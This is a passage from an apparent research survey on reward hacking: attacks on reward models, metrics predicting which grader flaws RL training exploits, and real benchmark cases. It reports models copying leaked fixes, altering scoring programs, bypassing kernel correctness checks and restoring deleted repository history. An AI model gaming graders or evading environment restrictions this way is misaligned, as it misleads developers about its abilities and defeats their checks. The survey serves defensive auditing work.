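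Of the three reward models, one gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another didn't penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third didn't penalize missing punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, so developers have to test the exact reward model they will train with.

#### Retraining on the adversary's responses

Successful attacks can also serve as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of them with better-than-average ordinary responses, labeled the adversary's response as the worse one in each pair, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on human preference data with the new reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as before.

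The best gold score in the controlled experiment rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that training could run longer without going wrong. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The whole procedure took about three times as much compute as ordinary training.

The researchers repeated the search that had supplied the new training data, so the attack's failure is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. A different search may still succeed, just as new attacks succeeded against repaired program-based graders.

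### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, avoided using a second model by searching only among obviously bad responses. They trained a policy with GRPO but applied a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary to its output before the reward model scored it. The reward model therefore always received gibberish, and the policy learned which gibberish scored well.

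The main target was a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of how often reward models pick the better response. The model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5. With one kind of scrambling, the gibberish averaged 43.8, and all 800 samples beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. With another, it averaged 33.6 and won 97.6% of the time. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never won, so the reward model doesn't overrate all strange text, and training was needed to find the strings it does overrate.

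The scores also depended on response length. In one of the attacks, the first 1,792 tokens of the responses scored about 7 on average, and the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. A tester who tried only shorter responses would not have seen an alarming score.

### Does unnatural text matter?

One could argue that these attacks have little to do with real training. A competent language model doesn't write 2,000 tokens of gibberish, and developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward to discourage the policy from moving far from its starting point. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, where β sets the penalty's strength.

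The penalty's effect can be calculated. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the probability of response y under the starting policy and R(y) is its score. An exploit therefore becomes more common than honest responses if its extra reward exceeds β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was at the start.

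Suppose β is 0.01. An exploit 1,000 times rarer than honest work needs an extra reward of only 0.01 × 6.9 ≈ 0.07, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. Gibberish needs far more: if the starting policy gave each of 2,048 tokens a probability of 1 in 128,000, roughly the size of a current vocabulary, the logarithm would be about 24,000 and the extra reward would have to exceed 240. The gibberish beat GPT-5's answers by only 26, and a policy in training would never sample it by chance. The objection is therefore right about gibberish under a penalty of this size.

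It is less convincing for weaker penalties. Wolf and colleagues used a β of 0.0001, at which the gibberish would need an extra reward of only 2.4. This comparison is rough because reward models use different scales, and repetitive text is less improbable than the calculation assumes. Some training, including Wang's, has no penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

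A policy can exploit a learned grader without writing anything unnatural. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. In Wang's experiments, one judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 27% to about 49% by the time the policy had moved only 5 to 7 nats, about as far as choosing the best of several hundred to a few thousand responses would move it. The accepted answers were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. One was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

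Odd examples can also help with ordinary training. Adv-RM's attacks included text without punctuation and text with nonsense in the middle, yet retraining the reward model on them let normal policies train longer before their quality fell. At least some of the weaknesses these attacks exposed must also have mattered in normal training. A 100% attack success rate does not mean that training is certain to go wrong, but a developer who dismisses every unnatural exploit would discard useful training data.

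### Flaws that both models share

Adv-RM can't find a flaw that both reward models share. If both give a bad response a score of 2, the adversary's reward is −18, the same as for a good response with those scores, so the method steers the adversary away from shared flaws. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss bad responses that exploit such flaws.

Many flaws aren't shared between reward models. The two models in the controlled experiment had the same training data and differed only in their random seed, yet the adversary succeeded on every test prompt, so the flaws it found came from chance differences in training. But if human raters tended to prefer long or flattering answers, every reward model trained on their choices is likely to learn the same preference, and comparing the models won't expose it.

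*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* tests this kind of flaw. Among other things, it measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the rate was 34% before reinforcement learning and 68% after ordinary training. It was 48% with an Adv-RM reward model, which removed more than half of the increase, and 36% with the Auditor's adjustments to the reward. The paper attributes Adv-RM's weaker result to biases that both of its reward models had learned from the same data. That explanation fits how Adv-RM works, although the comparison comes from the paper that introduced the competing method.

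The Auditor has an advantage because it uses the reward model's internal activations, not just its score. Among high-scoring responses, genuine ones averaged 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the score hardly distinguished them. The Auditor's average confidence that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. A reward model's activations can therefore contain information about an exploit that its score doesn't reflect. In principle, a second reward model with the same blind spot in its scores could still help if a tester examined its activations.

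This approach requires access to the reward model's internals and a set of genuine responses to learn from. Adversarial Reward Auditing takes its genuine examples from the preference data and checks them against separate measures for each task. The paper acknowledges that the method may not catch failures caused by faults in the preference data.

The same problem can affect the gold models that researchers use to judge success. Gao and colleagues warn that their proxy and gold models may be correlated in a way that a reward model and real people are not. If so, an exploit that works on both models looks like an improvement. Testers need evidence from outside the preference data to find such flaws. For mathematics, they can use the correct answer. For other tasks, they can pair a response with a question it wasn't written for, as Tiwari and colleagues did, and know without a second model that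 it should score low.

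## Whether tests before training predict what training exploits

A developer whose tests find many flaws needs to know which ones the model is likely to exploit. Several research teams have studied this by auditing a grader, training a model against it, and comparing the results.

### A more accurate judge that did worse

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a copy of a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to judge mathematics answers. On answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the original model recognized 49% of the correct ones and the fine-tuned copy recognized 62%. When the copy accepted an answer, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the original.

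The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using each judge in turn to reassess answers that the checker rejected. GPT-4o regraded samples at each checkpoint to test whether the rewards were still deserved. They were with the original judge, but with the more accurate copy, the reward shot up after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's grades fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or a long string of random characters, and the judge accepted both. The same judge also failed on two other datasets.

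Afterwards, Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on both judges. The copy accepted 18.8% of them on average and the original 12.3%, so these probes ranked the judges correctly, which accuracy had not done. The probes were less useful for predicting which flaw the policy would exploit. Single symbols ranked third among the 13 kinds by how often the copy accepted them, and random characters ranked tenth, at only 10.6%. A developer who repaired the worst flaw first would have started with answers that claim special authority. The original judge accepted random characters twice as often as the copy did, yet the policy never exploited the original judge.

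A near-zero failure rate was more informative. The judge xVerify-3B accepted 0.4% of the worthless answers, and the policy trained against it earned rewards within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for all 550 steps.

### Multiplying two rates

Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge. Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a number that a developer can calculate before training. GRPO can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore define a pattern's *exposure* as

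exposure = N · p · f,

where N is the number of answers sampled per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern can expect per step at the start of training.

Suppose the policy produces 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 ≈ 3.1 rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2. Exposure therefore predicts that the policy will exploit the first pattern, even though the judge accepts the second more often.

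To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed a policy that produced such patterns at various rates. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with 14 kinds of worthless answer. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they trained three versions of the model so that every kind appeared at every level. They measured p by sampling each version and f by giving each judge the same worthless answers for 471 problems.

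The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers that followed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2.

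Exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate is smaller on another measure. If one picks an exploited and an unexploited pattern at random from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, and the false-positive rate does so 93.7% of the time. The judge's ordinary accuracy does so only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most patterns hardly ever fool most judges, and either exposure or the false-positive rate is enough to rule those out. Exposure is mainly useful for choosing among the rest.

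### Predictions made in advance

In the main runs, worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than one would expect in practice. The researchers therefore trained six more policies, each on data with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and one of exposure's two factors predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

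| Pattern | Share of policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim of special authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| Unsupported claim of proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| Single symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| Opening phrase with no answer | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| Unsupported claim of proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Imitation of a system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

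A second run for each pair gave the same result, so exposure predicted the result correctly all six times. The researchers had also predicted when exploitation would begin, using a pattern from the main runs, in which the starting step was roughly 281 divided by the exposure. All six starting steps fell within the predicted ranges, but the ranges were wide (44 to 153 in one case), and exploitation always began earlier than the central estimate.

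In another four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer patching a flaw might, and predicted what the policy would exploit instead. Predictions based on exposure were right in three of the four runs, and those based on the false-positive rate were right in none. In two of these runs, the blocked pattern was the one the policy had originally exploited first, and blocking it delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. Patching the most exposed flaw may therefore achieve little if the next one is nearly as exposed.

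Lyu and colleagues also retested the two judges from the earlier study, an original and a more accurate copy, with the same starting policies for both. On hard problems, the policy exploited the copy in all three runs and the original in one. The copy accepted one symbol on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. Huang and colleagues had averaged over several symbols, which hid most of this difference: the averages were 29.5% for the copy and 23.6% for the original. A policy needs only one string that works, so a tester should report the rate for each string as well as the average.

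A large, recent model can still be an unreliable judge. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted the same symbol on 85% of problems but almost no other pattern. Qwen3.8-27B, released the same year, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained on a set of hard problems, which the untrained model had solved in one or two of eight attempts, and a set of easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. All 12 runs with exploitation used the hard problems, although some patterns on the easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4. The judges were equally lenient on both sets, accepting 14.7% of worthless answers.

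The difference comes from GRPO's comparison of each answer with others to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers, a pattern that it accepts at rate f has an average advantage of roughly

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

At the start of training, the judges that policies later exploited accepted about 20% of all answers on hard problems and about 65% on easy ones.

| Problems | Pattern accepted 60% of the time | Pattern accepted 90% of the time |
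| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard (q = 0.20) | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Easy (q = 0.65) | −0.10 | 0.52 |

On the easy problems, the pattern accepted 60% of the time does worse than an average answer, so training discourages it. The other pattern still gains, but less than a third as much as on hard problems. The easy and hard problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference. Multiplying a pattern's advantage over the average answer by p gives a better score than exposure, and this score ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 99.3% of the time. A developer can calculate it from the same data plus the judge's overall acceptance rate.

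### Later takeovers

Exposure describes the starting policy, but the policy changes as it exploits the judge. Once most answers follow one pattern, the average acceptance rate approaches the rate for that pattern. Another pattern can then become more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the dominant one and the policy still sometimes produces it.

This happened in six runs, and each time the later pattern had the higher false-positive rate. In three of the runs with two patterns, the later pattern replaced the first by step 300, even though its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 succeeded first in any run. In another run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had already disappeared from the policy's answers, so it never took over.

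The false-positive rate is therefore still useful, because it shows where a long run may end up. A developer could also measure exposure again at later checkpoints. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this, but their measurement took only 4,000 samples, about 5% of the answers in one training run.

### Policies that never produced the patterns

Without the added examples, the model that Lyu and colleagues used wrote only 19 worthless answers in 174,760 samples, and none of three training runs led to exploitation. The experiment shows what happens once a policy tends to write such answers, but not how often ordinary training data creates that tendency.

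Policies can learn exploits without being deliberately seeded with them. The 7-billion-parameter policy that Huang and colleagues trained did so, as did the policy in Zhao and colleagues' run that collapsed into opening phrases. Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per step, or about 3.7 million by step 450, which is 48 times as many as in a whole run by Lyu and colleagues. Their policy therefore had many more chances to produce a rare exploit, although a single successful exploit also has less influence on training in a larger batch.

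Training data can accidentally teach a model to cheat. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which a policy could overwrite its own tests. Six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of eight models trained without those solutions also learned to cheat.

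Chance also affects whether training exploits a flaw. According to the survey, Li and colleagues trained a policy against the same judge with ten random seeds, and it collapsed in five of the runs. An audit that finds a serious flaw can give a developer good reason to expect exploitation, but a single clean training run doesn't prove the audit wrong.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied ordinary bugs rather than worthless answers. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 more per task. Zhang trained pairs of models on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding one model in each pair on the original tests and the other on only the added tests. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang registered the central hypotheses before collecting the data.

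In an audit before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the added tests. This share strongly predicted which tasks would reward wrong solutions during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. On tasks that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded solutions failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The correlations for two other model families were 0.81 and 0.70.

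The added tests have faults, so Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded solutions that failed them. Of these, 47.6% had real bugs. In the others, the added tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task didn't allow, required a convention the task didn't specify, or timed out. Successive rounds of review lowered the figure from 68.8%, which suggests that a quick check would have overstated the problem.

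The faulty rewards did almost no measurable harm. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the added tests, but the model trained on the added tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The share of rewarded solutions that failed the added tests stayed near 15% throughout training.

According to Zhang, training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. On the task that produced the most of these failures, all 55 solutions with confirmed bugs were different programs, so the policy hadn't settled on a single trick. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. When a correct and a buggy solution to the same task both pass, they get the same reward, so GRPO doesn't favor the buggy one. All the reinforcement goes to buggy solutions only when every passing solution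 in a group is buggy, which happened in about 12% of the groups where any solution passed.

The high correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the audit predicts exploitation. The audit sampled the untrained model, and training hardly changed which errors the model made or where they appeared. The audit is still useful for repairs, because fixing the tests for the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of the undeserved rewards.

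Zhang later extended the training of the two other families to 800 steps and again found no growth. The experiment would probably have detected a modest increase in one family, but in the other it would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

### Random and persistent errors

Some studies conclude that training tolerates a lot of grader error, and others report that it collapses. These studies often define error differently. A *random* error doesn't depend on what the answer contains, as if the grader sometimes tossed a coin. A *persistent* error occurs every time the grader scores the same answer.

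Suppose a grader randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and correct ones 0.8, so correct answers still have an advantage of 0.7. In general, the advantage is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues predict slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative. Experiments with code matched these predictions. Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful than false negatives at equal J, but Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false negatives more harmful when training on grade-school arithmetic.

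In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues (2026) reversed the rewards for up to 15% of groups of answers, and the model still scored within 2 points of one trained without reward errors. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points, so the tolerable error rate also depends on how the errors are spread.

Persistent errors can be far worse, because a policy can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a grader for arithmetic tasks. When the grader accepted any answer containing a particular common word, the success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it accepted any answer that opened with a particular word, the rate stopped rising at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The size of the drop tracked the trigger's advantage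 multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start. Lyu and colleagues found that nearly the same product predicted exploitation.

The errors in MBPP are persistent too, but each affects only one task. A buggy sorting program that passes the tests for sorting won't pass the tests for another task. A symbol that fools a judge on 63% of problems can be reused, so each success makes the policy more likely to use it on the next problem. This difference is probably much of the reason that Huang and colleagues saw a collapse while Zhang measured negligible harm. A tester who finds a false positive should therefore try the same trick on other tasks.

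### Training with an exact measure of the true reward

All these studies had to estimate which rewards were deserved. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which this can be calculated exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and the model must cite the features responsible for the decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out which ones mattered.

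The true reward combines *precision*, the share of cited features that are necessary, with *recall*, the share of necessary features that are cited. If three features are necessary and an explanation cites those three and five others, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1. The usual formula for combining them, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), gives about 0.55. A grader that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to determine the decision would give this explanation full marks.

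The researchers built graders with different faults and audited each one with prepared explanations. The *selection error* is the probability that the grader prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each grader for 150 steps. The model's true score was 0.73 before training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from separate runs.

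| Grader | Selection error | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Treats some similar features as the same | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Checks recall only | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Checks sufficiency only | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The graders that checked only sufficiency or recall scored explanations too generously on average, and the model exploited both by citing more and more features. The grader that scored only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage, because it soon gave every answer full marks, which left no signal on 137 of 150 steps. The researchers needed a short trial run as well as the audit to predict this.

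Misreading 15% of features did a lot of harm. This is consistent with the finding that training tolerates 15% noise, because the two percentages measure different things. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one affects 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80% of explanations.

The audit also corrected the researchers' informal guess that training would exploit an LLM judge. They had expected this because the judge's scores at the start of training were well above the true ones. The audit found that the judge ranked explanations fairly well (a selection error of 0.09) and was slightly too strict overall. The trained model ended at 0.87, the same as the average with the exact grader.

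The audit predicted the kind of failure but not how bad it would be. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, settings and a second model. Training against the sufficiency grader lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and five attempts to explain the difference failed. They had fitted a formula for the damage after the first set of runs, but its constants didn't fit the repeat runs.

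It also required an exact true reward, which hardly any real task has. Without one, a developer could estimate the selection error from pairs of answers that people have ranked, but the estimate would be less certain.

### An exploit outside the tests

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened with a grader built for practical use. The grader scores agents that handle email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. It compares every action that changes something with a reference action, requiring an exact match for fields such as an email's identifier and using an LLM judge for free text.

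The researchers tested the grader by altering the reference actions in ways known to keep them correct or make them wrong, much like the edited runs in Abrich's audit. They also compared it with human labels on 450 real runs, and it agreed 98% of the time. But when they trained an agent on an early version of the grader, the agent learned to send the user messages full of increasingly complex code that contained no answer, and the judge accepted them. This happened on search tasks, where the final message is the only action the grader checks. The researchers stopped it by adding a check on message style.

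Froger and colleagues don't say whether the altered actions or the human comparison came before the exploit, so the case isn't a clear example of a test failing to predict one. It does fit their acknowledgment that altered reference actions catch only behavior that somebody anticipated. The 450 runs came from agents trying to do the tasks, so even perfect agreement on those runs would have been little evidence of how the judge would score an agent that had learned to fool it.

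### Model size and training length

The best-known early evidence on how an agent's capability affects exploitation comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which tested nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic control and an Atari game. Agents with larger networks, longer training or finer control over their actions often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable agents. In one traffic task, small networks helped cars merge onto a highway, but larger ones learned to block the entrance, which kept average speed on the highway high while other cars waited. Some of these changes happened abruptly as capability increased, so results from smaller networks gave little warning of them.

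Later results with language models are partly consistent with this. In one of the repeat runs by Arunkumar and colleagues, a weakly prepared model lost only 0.02 when trained against the sufficiency grader. Better preparation before reinforcement learning raised the loss to 0.09, apparently because the model had become competent enough to exploit the grader. But more capability can also reduce exploitation, because a model that already solves most of its problems gains less from a trick, as the easy problems showed. Exploitation also depends on the kind of model. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, the two models that cheated after seeing examples were both Qwen models, while a Llama model of similar size did not cheat.

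Training length may explain other differences. By the exposure study's rough timing rule, exploitation of a pattern with an exposure of 0.5 would start at about step 575, and those runs ended at step 300. The rule may not hold at such low exposures, but a short trial can't rule out exploits that develop slowly. Zhang's runs were longer and still showed no growth, as one would expect if bugs confined to single tasks don't spread however long training lasts.

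The models these audits followed through training had 1 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models. A larger model may produce patterns that no tester listed, and exposure can't be calculated for those.

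## What graders in use have shown

Most reports of exploits by the strongest models come from evaluations rather than controlled training. People usually found these exploits while studying something else, when they noticed a suspiciously high score or an odd transcript.

### Fixes left within reach

SWE-bench builds its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. The agent gets the project as it was before the fix, so the benchmark has to remove the later history, which contains the answer. IQuestLab announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its coding model IQuest-Coder-V1. Outside users then found from IQuestLab's published run records that the model still had access to the later history. According to Wang and colleagues, the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from that history. AiCybr's review *IQuest-Coder-V1* attributes this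 to outdated copies of the test environment and gives a corrected score of 76.2%.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes a larger leak at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without knowing which had passed. The model had found the published fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the project history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. After Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so a developer who tested the benchmark only with that model would have seen almost no problem.

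In both cases, the score fell by far fewer points than had come from copied answers. A quarter of IQuest-Coder's 81.4% is about 20 points, but the correction lowered its score by only 5.2. For Opus 4.8, 63% of 87.1% is about 55 points, but the stricter setup lowered its score by only 14.1. If results on the other tasks stayed the same, each model could solve about three quarters of the copied tasks by itself. The drop in score therefore greatly understates how often the models copied. This matters for training because a copied fix gets the same reward as an original one, even on tasks that the model could have solved.

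SWE-bench's maintainers have removed the later history from their environments, but IQuestLab and Cursor had both used copies from before the fix. Each needed to audit the copy it was running, because auditing the latest version would not have helped.

Removing the history may not be enough during training. According to the technical report on Alibaba's coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next, the developers had cut the links to the original repositories. In later stages of reinforcement learning, agents began trying to restore the links or download the history again.

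### Submissions that interfere with scoring

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that models exploited the grader unusually often on RE-Bench, its research engineering benchmark. Wang and colleagues summarize METR's finding as exploits in more than 30% of runs by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some exploits altered the scoring program while it ran, which worked because the grader didn't isolate that program from the submission. The 30% figure doesn't show how much the exploits raised the average score.

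Models have exploited scores without being told to. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week course project, o3 exploited the score in all ten runs of one task, and in three of ten when the instruction gave more context. *EvilGenie* (2025) cites a later METR study in which GPT-5 exploited the score in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. That study combined RE-Bench with another set of tasks, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure improvement between models.

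A few ordinary trial runs can reveal a frequent exploit. If a model exploits a task in 30% of runs, ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one exploit. If it does so in 2.3% of runs, the chance is 21%, and a developer would do better to instruct an agent to attack the grader.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing GPU kernels, and announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers reran some of the kernels, and one reported that a supposedly fast kernel was about three times slower than the standard code. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The grader had not ensured that the output it checked came from the kernel. Later work on grading such kernels, described by Zeng and colleagues, protects the checking code,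 varies the inputs and measures time more reliably.

### Tests that reject correct work

The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found mostly the opposite fault. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

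- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't mention, such as a particular function name.
- In 18.8%, they checked features that the task description left out.
- The other 5.1% had various problems.

Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that wrong solutions could pass, but both of its main categories concern correct solutions that fail. The 82 faulty tasks would be 16.4% of the benchmark even if the other 362 tasks were flawless. The earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* was 5% to 10%.

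OpenAI looked at tasks that a model kept failing, which is where tests that reject correct work are likely to be. Tests that accept wrong work are easier to find among tasks that models pass. Rajan looked for tests of this second kind and found that 25% to 28.5% of the audited coding tasks accepted a wrong patch. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS rejected about a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. These results aren't comparable, because the first is a share of tasks and the second is a share of patches, but neither conflicts with OpenAI's result.

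In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation after the audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The agents blamed overly weak tests in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, while this was the engineers' most common explanation in 9.4%. Estimates of false positives can therefore differ by a factor of two even when reviewers examine the same tasks.

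The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks by then. If 27.4% to 34.1% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score between 66% and 73%. So at least 8 to 14 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to match the tests, and others may come from weak tests or copied fixes. Memory is another possibility. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one task, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't, and the later software version that introduced it.

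A test that rejects correct work can also encourage exploitation. If it rejects every ordinary solution, honest attempts earn no reward and an exploit may be the only way to score. *EvilGenie* identified nine programming problems whose tests demanded an arbitrary choice or contradicted the task. Models exploited the grader much more often on these than on the others. In GRPO training, an exploit that was the only accepted response in its group would get the strongest possible reinforcement.

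### Shortcuts that agents didn't take

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 36 tasks from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work. The audit covered each task's environment, its grader and, where available, what the agent had done. It found a shortcut to a higher score in 24 tasks. In 11 of these the shortcut was in the scoring process, in 8 the agent could read information that the task should have hidden, in 4 the answer was publicly known, and in 1 the data was predictable.

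The study's abstract describes this as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7% of the tasks. The detailed results support a weaker claim, because several agents did the work honestly. In one task, the environment contained the expected results of a database operation, but the agent never read them and wrote a real implementation, so its score was legitimate even though the grader was flawed. In another, the agent was supposed to search for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts a list, but it got full marks by submitting a published optimal design instead.

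*BenchShield* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It found exploitation in 314 of 456 agent runs, but the benchmarks' ordinary records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the reward. Inspection before a run can find the conditions that make an exploit possible, but finding out whether one worked requires a record of what the grader used to calculate the score.

### Tests that target these flaws

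Two further cases show how much the effort a test needs can vary. In WildClawBench, an agent that was supposed to summarize a book chapter read the file and stopped. Shao and colleagues report that the empty submission got full marks, even though the benchmark's own validity check had marked it as invalid. A single empty submission would have revealed this flaw. In EdgeBench, one task returned an error for each test case, and an agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden targets, so an attacker with three attempts would have missed the flaw.

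| Flaw | Test that targets it | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixes in the project history or on the web | An agent looks for the reference fix in the environment | It must use the copy and network settings of the real run |
| Submissions can alter the scoring program | An agent attacks the grader | A weaker attacker may fail |
| Output may not come from the kernel | Submit a kernel that computes nothing | The memory must be in the same state as in a real run |
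| Tests require unstated details | Run several independent correct solutions | Someone has to confirm that they are correct |
| Empty work gets full marks | Submit nothing | It finds only the crudest faults |
| Feedback reveals hidden targets | Attack with as many submissions as a real run allows | It may be expensive |

Choosing the right test is easier once the flaw is known, but most of these tests are standard, and only the last needs an unusually long search. Mutation testing would have missed most of the faults in OpenAI's first audit, because it doesn't measure false negatives.

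### What builders do beforehand

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, describe one of the most thorough procedures. Their benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, and a separate environment grades each submission. Before accepting a task, they did the following:

1. They checked that a missing or invalid submission got the lowest score and that the unchanged starting solution got the expected baseline.
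2. They instructed agents to raise the score without doing the work, including with access to the grader's source code.
3. They required approval from three human reviewers.

After construction, 14 models made 2,912 ordinary attempts. Language models read every run, and people checked each exploit that was counted. There were exploit attempts in 38 runs (1.3%). Eight of those runs earned some reward, none by tampering with the grader. The count leaves out the instructed attacks, which show what an agent can do when told to cheat but not how often models cheat unprompted.

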